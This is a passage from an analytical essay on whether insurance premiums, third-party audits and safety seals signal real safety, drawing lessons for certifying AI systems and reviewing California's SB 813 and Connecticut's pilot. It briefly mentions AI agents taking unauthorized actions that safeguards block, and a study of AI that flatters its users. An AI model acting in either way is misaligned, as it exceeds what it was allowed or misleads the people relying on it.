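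Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers estimate the chance and cost of a lawsuit, not how well the company is run. Underwriters dislike fast growth, for example, because shareholders sue when it stops. One said that some excellent investments would be terrible D&O risks, while he would gladly insure some companies he would never invest in.

Insurers' scrutiny also changes with the market. Baker and Griffith did their interviews between late 2004 and early 2006, after the collapse of the energy company Enron frightened insurers and while they still had the power to ask hard questions. An underwriter recalled that if he asked a question nobody else was asking during the previous period of low prices, a competitor would take the business. A broker described an insurer that offered very good deals on difficult customers at the end of a month in which it had missed its sales target. Another broker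 said the new attention to governance was already fading. A company's premium could therefore fall without any improvement in how its managers behaved.

Underwriters reported discounts and surcharges of up to 15% based on governance scores from the Corporate Library, an outside rating service. On a $1m base premium, the difference between the best and worst scores could be $300,000. An investor who treated the score and the premium as independent evidence would therefore be counting the score twice.

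In the United States, investors could not see D&O premiums. Griffith argued in 2006 that the SEC should require companies to disclose their premiums and policy terms, and Core had already suggested that American shareholders would find the premiums useful. Investors would need the terms too, because a company that knew they were watching its premium could lower it by buying less cover. Disclosing the policy limit would also let plaintiffs' lawyers see how much money was available. Canada shows that disclosure is feasible, but Core did not study whether Canadian investors took any notice of it.

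### Computer break-ins

Cyber insurance is a closer precedent for AI because the risk is new and changes quickly, and insurers have to judge technical defences they didn't build. The insurance covers a company's own losses and its liabilities to others after a computer attack or malfunction, as Romanosky explains in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

American insurers file their policies and pricing formulas with state regulators, so researchers can read them. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, investigates how insurers price cyber risk and whether they can tell risky customers from safe ones. The study examined nearly 200 policies (Weber 2018, *RAND draft report on cyber insurance sees more exclusions from IoT*).

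Many of the cyber insurance policies in the study charged a flat rate based on expected losses, so good security earned no discount. Others varied the price with the customer's assets or revenue, its industry, and the policy's limit and deductible, but not with its security. Only the more sophisticated policies also used the customer's answers to a security questionnaire, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017).

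Even where security controls affect premiums, other factors can hide their effect. Suppose an insurer charges a small company a base price of $10,000 and a large one $30,000, then multiplies the price by between 0.8 and 1.2 depending on the company's answers to a security questionnaire. A small company with the worst security pays $12,000, and a large company with the best pays $24,000. The large company pays twice as much despite its better security, because size affects the price more than the questionnaire does.

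In many lines of insurance, the insurer accepts what applicants write unless something looks wrong. It investigates closely only after a claim, when it can refuse to pay an applicant who misled it. This is much cheaper than checking every customer, and the threat of losing cover encourages honesty. But at any given time, most policyholders haven't been checked, so their premiums reflect only their own statements about their security.

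These findings date from when American cyber premiums were about $2bn a year. Ransomware losses later led many insurers to refuse customers who lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Whether a company can buy cover may now be more informative than the price it pays, but it shows only whether the company meets insurers' minimum security requirements.

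### Injuries at work

Workers' compensation, which pays employees for injuries at work regardless of fault, is a rare case where outsiders regularly see and use a number from insurance pricing. American rating bureaus compare an employer's past claims with those of similar employers and express the result as an experience modifier. A modifier of 0.8 cuts the premium by a fifth, and 1.2 raises it by a fifth. Construction clients often ask bidders for their modifiers, and some reject any bidder whose modifier is above 1.0.

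The modifier is a better signal of safety than the premium because it leaves out the employer's size and the insurer's costs. It works best for large employers, which have enough injuries for their record to reflect more than chance. But once clients use the modifier to choose contractors, a contractor with a bad record may lose work as well as pay more for insurance. The cheapest way to improve the modifier may then be to discourage injured workers from claiming. The modifier also counts only injuries to the employer's own workers, so a builder whose scaffolding falls on passers-by could still have a good record.

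### Seals and crash ratings

Insurers have also paid for tests whose results the public can see. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago in 1894, when electric wiring was causing fires that insurers had to pay for. Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers funded the laboratory, and they offer UL as a model for AI. All three have worked for AIUC.

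In its early years UL depended on companies that lost money if it passed a dangerous product. Its income now comes largely from manufacturers who want their products certified, and its commercial arm, UL Solutions, has been a listed company since 2024. The credit rating agencies went through a similar change when issuers replaced investors as their customers. UL has kept its reputation, so this arrangement doesn't always end badly. But unsafe lamps and kettles cause fires often enough for inspectors, insurers and customers to notice a lax tester, whereas the agencies' errors stayed hidden until house prices fell. An AI certifier that cited UL as a precedent would need to show that its mistakes would be noticed as quickly.

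Car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 and still pay for all of it. The institute crashes new cars, grades how well they protect people and publishes the results, so carmakers can't buy a better grade or hide a bad one. Ben-Shahar and Logue, whose work is discussed below, say in a shortened version published by the Cato Institute that the ratings help buyers choose safer cars and lead manufacturers to improve their designs.

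The IIHS comes closest of the cases here to a public safety signal that outsiders can trust. The insurers that fund it pay for many of the injuries when a car protects people badly, so they want accurate grades. The institute also repeats its tests on every important new model, and accidents are common enough to show whether cars with high grades have fewer injuries. Trout, Dattani and Kvist say that the institute contributed to a 90% fall in American road deaths per mile over the 20th century. It probably did, but so did better roads, seat belt laws and emergency medicine, and much of the fall came before the institute was founded in 1959.

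Yet the grade is separate from any premium, and it mostly concerns the safety of people inside the car. The Cato article notes that insurers who pay only for their own customers' injuries have no reason to count harm to others, and that heavy vehicles protect their drivers but injure other people more. A test funded by AI buyers' insurers might have a similar gap if it measured only the buyers' losses.

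The federal government also rates cars for safety, although the Cato article suggests that it could probably leave most of this work to the insurers. Insurer-funded ratings have existed alongside the government's for decades without replacing them, and car buyers can consult both. The government was able to keep testing partly because it could buy the same cars as anyone else.

### Boilers and nuclear plants

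Boiler insurance developed around inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to look for corrosion and faulty valves, and insured the boilers that passed. Customers were buying the inspection as much as the coverage. An inspector can find most of the faults that make a boiler explode, and the insurer pays for the damage if he misses one.

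Many American states accept insurers' inspections in place of their own. A state typically licenses an insurer's inspectors to carry out the inspections that the law requires, and the official who reads the report doesn't need to know the premium. The regulator relies on the insurer's judgement, but this arrangement has advantages that the bank rules on credit ratings lacked. The state examines the inspectors' qualifications, the inspectors apply a public engineering code, and a government inspector could repeat the inspection if the report seemed wrong.

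American nuclear plants receive safety grades that affect their insurance premiums but stay private. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect and grade plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, uses these grades in setting premiums for damage to the plants and for lost output. A poor grade costs an operator money and embarrasses the plant's managers in front of their peers.

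The institute does not publish the grades. The usual defence is that plant staff speak more openly to inspectors if their answers stay private. If so, publishing the grades could make them less accurate, and Griffith's remedy for D&O insurance would be harmful here. The insurance also covers the operators' own property and income, not injuries to the public, though a plant that avoids damaging its reactor will also avoid most accidents that could harm its neighbours.

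The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant and publishes its assessments. The private grade adds to this independent scrutiny, and outsiders can't use it as a reason to look less closely because they can't see it.

### Whether insurers make their customers safer

These cases are part of a longer debate over whether insurers can do some of the work of regulators. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that they can, because insurers collect better information about risk than government agencies and have a stronger reason to use it. An insurer loses profit when it sets an inaccurate premium, while an agency does not pay for the accidents that result from a bad rule.

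Insurers can also offer a discount for a precaution that a regulator would require. Companies that can install it cheaply will do so, and those that would find it very expensive can pay the higher premium. Car insurers often took about 20% off for drivers who fitted Lojack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. The device also protects other people's cars, because thieves can't tell which ones have it. No single driver would pay for that benefit, but an insurer with many customers might. Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that insurers' incentives sometimes differ from society's.

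The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are among the main sceptics. They argue that most of what insurers do to prevent losses may only offset losses that insurance itself caused, because insured customers have less reason to be careful, a problem that economists call moral hazard. Suppose a company has ten accidents a year without insurance. Once insured, it grows careless and would have 14, but the insurer's inspections reduce the number to 11. The insurer can truthfully claim to have prevented three accidents, though the company still has one more than it would have had without insurance.

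Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts this test and asks when insurers could pass it. He lists the complaints of the dissenters, who have found insurers underpricing risks to win market share and encouraging customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. He thinks insurance has little to add for small risks and for accidents that harm the buyer of a product, because customers already punish companies for those. He expects it to help most with catastrophes that harm people who are not customers. That would be useful for advanced AI, but Trout also thinks it would need government intervention. (He states that AIUC, his employer, did not fund the research.)

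Insurers may even benefit if a danger persists. *The Dark Side of Insurance* gives the example of kidnap insurance. Some commentators believe it encourages kidnapping by making ransoms easier to collect, and more kidnapping increases the demand for insurance. The paper raises the same worry about cyber insurance. An insurer wants fewer claims this year than it priced for, but it would lose its market if the danger disappeared.

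Which side the evidence favours depends on the line of insurance. The Cato article cites some direct evidence that basing workers' compensation premiums on past claims made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. In directors and officers (D&O) insurance, by contrast, Baker and Griffith reported in a companion article that insurers do not provide governance services, though they charge badly governed companies more.

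Insurance prices can also be informative even if insurance doesn't prevent accidents. If the insurer in the example knew that its careless customer would have 11 accidents, it could charge exactly the right premium, which would accurately signal a danger that the insurance had slightly increased. A regulator could therefore accept most of what Abraham and Schwarcz say and still use premiums as a signal.

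### When a price carries information

Premiums were most informative where claims were frequent. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are safe and half are risky, and the insurer can judge them only by their claims. One customer has gone ten years without a claim.

| Chance of a claim each year, safe customer | Chance of a claim each year, risky customer | Chance that a customer with ten clean years is risky |
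|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 5% |
| 2% | 4% | 45% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 49.8% |

In the first row, the insurer can be almost certain after ten clean years that the customer is the safe one. The second row is closer to the risk of a large lawsuit against a company's directors, and there the insurer learns little from ten clean years. In the third row, the risky customer has the same 0.1% chance of disaster as system B in the earlier example, ten times the safe customer's chance, yet ten years of records barely move the insurer's estimate from 50%.

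The losses also have to fall on the insurer. Baker and Griffith cite a study by Baker and Thomas Farrish that found liability insurers selectively excluding claims to keep the costs of gun violence out of their policies. A gun maker's premium would then barely reflect how many people its guns killed, however careful the underwriter was. D&O insurers do bear the cost of bad governance, because they can't separate it from the other lawsuits they cover.

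Where losses are rare, insurers have to judge risk by inspection instead of past claims. Boiler insurers could do this because engineers knew which faults caused explosions, and pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built. Cyber insurers that relied on questionnaires lacked both a long claims record and reliable information about their customers' defences. Competition can also undermine good inspection, as when the D&O underwriter lost customers to a rival who asked fewer questions.

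Nuclear operators grade the small things that happen often, such as maintenance errors and staff responses to alarms, instead of waiting for accidents. An insurer of AI agents could likewise examine near misses, such as unauthorized actions that a safeguard blocked, and charge more for systems that had many. The premium would reflect the risk of catastrophe only if small failures predict large ones. Nuclear engineers can examine that link in decades of operating records, but AI insurers are only beginning to collect theirs.

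## Experiments on paid inspectors and safety seals

An insurer that approves an unsafe boiler pays for the damage if it explodes. Most inspectors have no such financial stake, and the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Researchers have compared these inspectors' findings with independent measurements, first for websites and then for factories. Others have tested how people react to safety seals on AI systems.

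### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who should visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and boiler gases. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files false reports, and can cut off electricity and water to a plant that does not submit an audit.

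Nobody involved trusted the reports. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although an honest audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator gave the audits only a cursory review and kept sending its own inspectors, who visited nearly four in five plants in the year before the experiment. In this case the unreliable audits did not crowd out official inspections, presumably because the regulator knew they were unreliable.

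The researchers randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants in the experiment for new rules and randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

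The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated some of those auditors' readings, without warning the auditors that they might. The results below are based on the study's regression estimates for all pollutants.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | Readings within the limit, according to the repeat visit |
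|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 85% | 56% |
| New rules | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, 29% of readings were false reports of compliance. The new rules cut that share by about four-fifths. Auditors hired by plants had also understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average (a measure of the typical spread of readings), and the new rules reduced that understatement by nearly 70%.

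Under the old system, 73% of the readings that auditors reported for soot and dust from boilers were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. Auditors seem to have written down a safe-looking number without measuring, which hid the dirty plants and kept the clean ones from standing out.

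Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. This difference can't be due to better auditors volunteering for the scheme, because the comparison is within the same firm.

About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups and found that those under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had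 long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant, or cut off its power, for a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where the plant expected a penalty. Similarly, an accurate AI certificate would do little to improve a system if nobody acted on a bad result.

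Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much random assignment, central payment, repeat visits or accuracy bonuses each contributed. Their sample was too small to test the parts separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but faces no checks can keep the money without reporting more accurately. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat visits.

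The evidence on the bonuses is weaker because the researchers did not randomise their timing. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, but something else may have changed that year. The trial is therefore better evidence for the whole package than for any single reform, such as the New York agreement that made issuers pay rating agencies up front.

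Repeat tests might be easier for AI than for factories, since a second laboratory could run the same test on a stored copy of the system. They would catch a certifier who skipped or falsified a test, but not one who honestly ran a test that missed the danger. Nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe as directly as the colleges in Gujarat could measure pollution.

### Privacy seals on websites

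In the late 1990s, organisations began selling seals that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compares certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular. It focuses on TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, which charged up to $7,999 a year.

Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. It gave a different email address to every form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Untrustworthy sites were therefore about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on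 seeing it.

Edelman checked whether the result arose only because certified sites had more features that could fail a test. Among sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms, the difference was smaller but remained.

Dubious sites wanted TRUSTe's seal because its early members were reputable companies, and visitors who had seen the seal on those companies' sites were likely to trust it elsewhere. In a blog post, Edelman (2006) pointed out that some certifiers earn a fee only when they approve an applicant. The agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model are paid the same way. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It had revoked only two seals in ten years, and it had not required any member site to make changes in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003.

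Edelman also looked at old membership lists. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% because these figures include less popular members.) He had no record of sites' past behavior, so he assumed that a site that was bad in 2006 had always been bad. Subject to that assumption, the trend fits the models in which a certifier builds a good reputation and then exploits it.

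BBBOnLine's rival seal did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) failed, though with so few sites this could be chance. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did and had a backlog of them. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined, while TRUSTe had more than a thousand members.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His measure also differs from what the seal promised, since a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe replied that his study contained inaccuracies and rested on unexplained assumptions, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It added that some of the worst sites he had named were no longer members, and that one had appeared on its list by mistake. The reply weakens some of his examples, but SiteAdvisor's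 errors would have affected uncertified sites too, so they don't easily explain why certified sites did worse.

In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed private seals such as TRUSTe and BBBOnLine as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. The companies that founded TRUSTe had wanted private certification to take the place of such regulation. The commission endorsed the seals before anyone had measured whether certified sites were safer. It might have chosen not to regulate even without them, so this doesn't prove that the seals displaced public rules.

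### Certification labels on AI systems

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the population by age and gender. Each chose one everyday use of AI, such as planning a route, and one with higher stakes, such as diagnosing a disease or approving a loan. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about a certification label, and rated the same systems again as if those systems had earned it. Average trust rose from 67 to 73 for the everyday uses and from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 5 and 8 points, respectively. The effects were small to medium, between 0.27 and 0.51 standard deviations.

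The study had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without a label. Some of the increase may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find, since they had just read about the label. A better design would give different labels to different people at random.

The label covered security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, but not how often the AI was right. Trust in medical AI still rose. Readers may be crediting the label with qualities that nobody tested, as happened with an early web seal called WebTrust. That seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but consumers expected better products from shops that displayed it.

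Later experiments have produced mixed results on whether labels raise trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?* that seals generally did not affect trust, but raised it among people who already trusted the institution that issued the seal.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany for a decision as well as an opinion. Participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much an online adviser should invest for them. A random quarter got an AI with no information about its quality. Others got an AI with either a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body known for testing cars, or a mathematical proof that it followed clients' preferences. The rest had a certified human adviser.

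| Adviser | Average sum invested | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | €51,673 | 3.16 |
| AI, TÜV certificate | €54,454 | 3.06 |
| AI, mathematical proof | €56,020 | 3.04 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | 3.27 |

The differences between the three AI advisers could easily be due to chance. But sums varied so much from person to person that the experiment couldn't rule out a moderate effect. Given that variation, the certificate could have done anything from lowering sums by about €5,000 to raising them by about €10,000. The money was also imaginary, and participants with the certified AI read a warning that few real advertisements would include, that certification did not ensure the AI worked correctly.

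*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a simple label did increase trust in an AI system and the intention to use it. A label that listed the principles the system met had a larger effect than one that did not. The first experiment had 128 participants, mostly in Germany, recruited through social media and direct messages. As in the Swiss survey, participants only reported what they would do in a scenario.

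De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. If the effect holds in real markets, developers would feel pressure to buy even an uninformative label, as in the example based on Lizzeri's model, and careful developers who couldn't afford one would lose trust.

The results may be mixed because a seal helps only when trust is low to begin with. This fits the Swiss survey, where the label helped more for high-stakes uses, but not the robo-adviser experiment, where trust started near the middle of the scale and didn't rise. Who issues the seal probably matters too, as Wischnewski and colleagues found, though TÜV is well known in Germany and its certificate still had no clear effect.

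Warnings can also change people's opinions more than their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on AI that flatters its users. Two of the three warnings lowered trust in the AI, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but the warnings had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. Warnings differ from safety seals, but the result is a reason to doubt that a seal would change people's behaviour as much as their stated trust.

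### Whether a seal reduces checking

None of these experiments measured whether a seal made people check less, which is the direct test of crowding out. A change in trust wouldn't show this, because a person may trust a certified system more and still examine it, or trust it no more than before and skip the examination because the paperwork looks complete.

In the Swiss study's interviews with 12 people, participants liked the idea that a label would spare them from examining the criteria themselves, though some warned that it could encourage "blind trust" if it came without figures on accuracy. One admitted that she often doesn't read such information, so for her a label would not replace any checking of her own. Members of the public can rarely inspect an AI system, so even a good experiment on them would reveal little about hospitals, banks and regulators, which can inspect one.

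In the robo-adviser experiment, participants whose AI came with a mathematical proof rated their confidence that they understood how it worked at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for those given no information. They had read slightly more about the AI, but nothing that would let them predict its investments. People who feel well informed may see less need to investigate, but Tausch and colleagues didn't give participants a chance to do so.

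Researchers could test this directly by asking procurement staff to choose an AI agent for their employer, with a bonus for a good choice and a penalty for a faulty one. The staff could spend part of the bonus to read the agent's test logs, some of which would contain evidence of a fault. The researchers would randomly assign them to see no seal, a seal that 19% of unsafe agents obtain, or a seal that 95% obtain, as in the earlier worked example, and would tell only some of them the pass rate. A fourth group would see proof of insurance instead.

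It would be worrying if people checked less with the lax seal as well as with the strict one, especially if they knew the lax seal's pass rate. If half of the staff normally read the logs, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 40%.

Regulators could run a similar test on their own inspectors. Gujarat's regulator agreed to randomise its audit rules, so another might agree to show its inspectors the certificates of a random half of the firms they oversee. It could then compare how often inspectors visited each half and how many faults they found.

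## How statutes and courts treat certificates, ratings and insurance

Judges and legislators have had to decide how much weight to give certificates without such experiments to guide them. American courts have long had rules on the use of insurance and private standards as evidence. Since 2025, lawmakers in California and Connecticut have debated whether AI certificates should carry more weight.

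### Insurance and private standards as evidence

Rule 411 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars parties from using whether someone had liability insurance to prove whether they acted negligently. An injured customer can't cite an AI company's lack of insurance as evidence that it was reckless, and the company can't cite its policy as evidence that it was careful. The committee that drafted the rule thought the link between insurance and fault was tenuous at best. It worried more that jurors who knew about a policy would decide the case on improper grounds, presumably by considering who could afford to pay.

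In court, insurance is mainly a source of money. Federal procedure requires a defendant to show the other side any insurance policy that might pay the judgment, so lawyers learn the policy limit early and use it when they negotiate a settlement. The jury normally hears nothing about the policy.

California's rule is narrower. It bars evidence that a person was insured only when the evidence is offered to show negligence or other wrongdoing. A developer might argue that the rule therefore allows it to present a low premium as a sign of care, but a judge would probably still exclude the premium as weak evidence.

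Rule 411 does not cover a certificate, which is a claim about the product. If the same firm issued the certificate and the policy, a judge could admit the test results and keep the policy from the jury. Courts would most likely treat such a certificate like compliance with an industry's customs or standards, which is evidence of care but not conclusive.

In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American east coast because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, so courts must decide for themselves what precautions are required. By the same reasoning, a developer whose AI system passed every test its industry uses could be negligent if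 the whole industry had neglected a cheap safeguard.

A public agency's approval sometimes counts for more. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state-law claims over the design of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration had approved through its strictest process. In 1996 the Court had allowed such claims over a device that had gone through a quicker process. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each strict review and 20 on each quick one. Both rulings depended on the wording of a federal statute, but they protected the manufacturer only where the government had examined the device closely.

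Some states directly reward companies for following private standards. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies an affirmative defence, which can defeat an otherwise valid claim, to certain lawsuits over data breaches. To use it, a company must show that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework.

### Lawsuits against certifiers

An injured person may also sue whoever certified the product. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware let someone injured by an exploding fire extinguisher proceed against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved it. Two years later a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes carrying the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation. The publisher argued that the seal was only an opinion, but the court rejected this because the magazine had presented itself as an independent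 expert that had examined the shoes. Both courts decided only that the claim could go ahead, not that the certifier had been careless.

The best-known modern case concerns breast implants. Until 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company that PIP chose and paid, had certified PIP's quality system since the late 1990s. It was one of the private bodies that European governments authorise to assess medical devices. Its inspectors announced their visits, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand, and nobody from TÜV tested the implants. Because PIP went bankrupt, patients sued TÜV Rheinland.

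In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left the question of damages for patients to national law, and national courts disagreed. Germany's highest civil court dismissed one patient's claim in 2017, but in 2020 it accepted that a careless certifier could owe patients compensation. French appeal courts found TÜV negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light. TÜV maintained throughout that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it.

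European rules now require certifiers of medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to carry their own liability insurance. The unannounced visits resemble the repeat visits in the Gujarat experiment, though those were far more frequent.

Insurers that inspect their customers have faced similar claims. In 1964 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an insurer whose engineers had carelessly inspected a construction hoist that later fell and killed several workers. Many state legislatures then passed laws protecting insurers from such suits so that insurers would keep inspecting. An insurer in those states still has a reason to inspect well, because it pays claims under the policy, but only up to the policy limit.

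### California's SB 813

In March 2025 SB 813, a bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would be an affirmative defence for anyone sued over an injury or property damage that the system caused, unless the misconduct was intentional.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this near total immunity. In its example, a company notices serious faults in a certified driving system but puts the cars on public roads anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold the company or the developer liable, and the certifier would at worst lose its designation.

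The staff also expected the legal shield to crowd out companies' own checks. A company using a certified system would have a reason not to examine it, because anything it found could later help prove intent. Even without that fear, the shield could discourage checks because the company would have less to lose from a fault, as in the earlier model of checking.

Opponents of the bill included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about lawsuits. The attorneys argued that a company could already tell a court that it had followed a good standard, and that following a bad one shouldn't protect anyone. Committee staff worried that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

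McNerney agreed to a weaker rule. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the 1 May 2025 version of the bill created "a rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care" if the system was certified at the time of the injury. A court would assume that the developer had been careful until it saw admissible evidence to the contrary. The presumption protected only developers, so the company that ran the faulty cars would again have risked having to pay damages.

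It is unclear how much difference the presumption would have made. In an ordinary negligence case the injured person already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that disappears once they produce some evidence adds little to their burden. It would have mattered most early in a lawsuit, when the evidence was still in the developer's files and a judge had to decide whether the claim could continue. Even so, the Appropriations Committee's staff described the bill as a shield against liability.

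The next version dropped the presumption, according to the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It also introduced independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the state would approve to assess AI systems. The version of 16 June 2026 did not state any role for audits in lawsuits. After an Assembly committee heard the bill on 1 July, McNerney added a clause on evidence, which remained in the law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September.

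| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defence for any defendant, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| June 2026 | None stated |
| Signed September 2026 | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applies when someone claims that an AI system caused harm. In such cases, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This mostly restates what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do, but it means a judge can't dismiss the audit as irrelevant. The injured person can also use the clause, for instance by showing that the auditor missed an obvious danger.

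The clause requires only that the audit followed an identified standard, so the auditor doesn't have to be an IVO. The agency in charge must consider existing standards, including those from private bodies, when it sets its criteria. An insurer-linked standard such as AIUC-1 might therefore qualify, though the law doesn't mention insurers.

Lawmakers also changed what a covered audit examines. An earlier 2026 text defined it as a test of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. In the final law, it assesses the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. A company with excellent procedures can still have a dangerous system, and a juror who hears that the company passed an "AI audit" may not realize that the audit assessed its procedures rather than the system.

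The payment rules also loosened. An earlier text barred an IVO from any financial dependence on the company it assessed. The final law lets the company pay market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This condition removes the incentive to inflate ratings that Bolton and colleagues modelled, but developers can still shop for a lenient auditor. IVOs must report annually on their methods and funding but need not publish failed audits. The 2025 versions would at least have required certifiers to report aggregate results.

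A court is better placed than a buyer to discover that a developer shopped for a favorable audit. Once a lawsuit begins, the injured person's lawyers can demand the developer's other audits, including any it failed. Buyers and regulators have to rely on what the developer chose to show them, often years earlier.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says that the framework takes effect on 1 January and is voluntary, so nobody has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency then has until the start of 2028 to write its criteria for IVOs and must state publicly that it does not endorse any AI system. An IVO's audit is much weaker than a regulatory licence, because the law gives it no legal privilege beyond its use as evidence.

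### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut passed a narrower scheme in the same year. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) describes section 33 of SB 5, the state's AI law, as the bill stood in April. From July 2027 the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that ends in June 2030. Each IVO must name the risks it will verify, set an acceptable level for each and explain how it will measure them. It must also send data to the attorney general.

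Evidence that an AI model passed verification is admissible only in private suits over personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the scope that the state approved. If an IVO verifies that an AI agent does not leak customers' data, and the agent then drains a customer's bank account, the developer can't use the verification in the customer's suit because it covered a different risk. This rule guards against the mistake that participants in the Swiss survey seem to have made, when a label that did not cover accuracy still raised their trust in medical AI.

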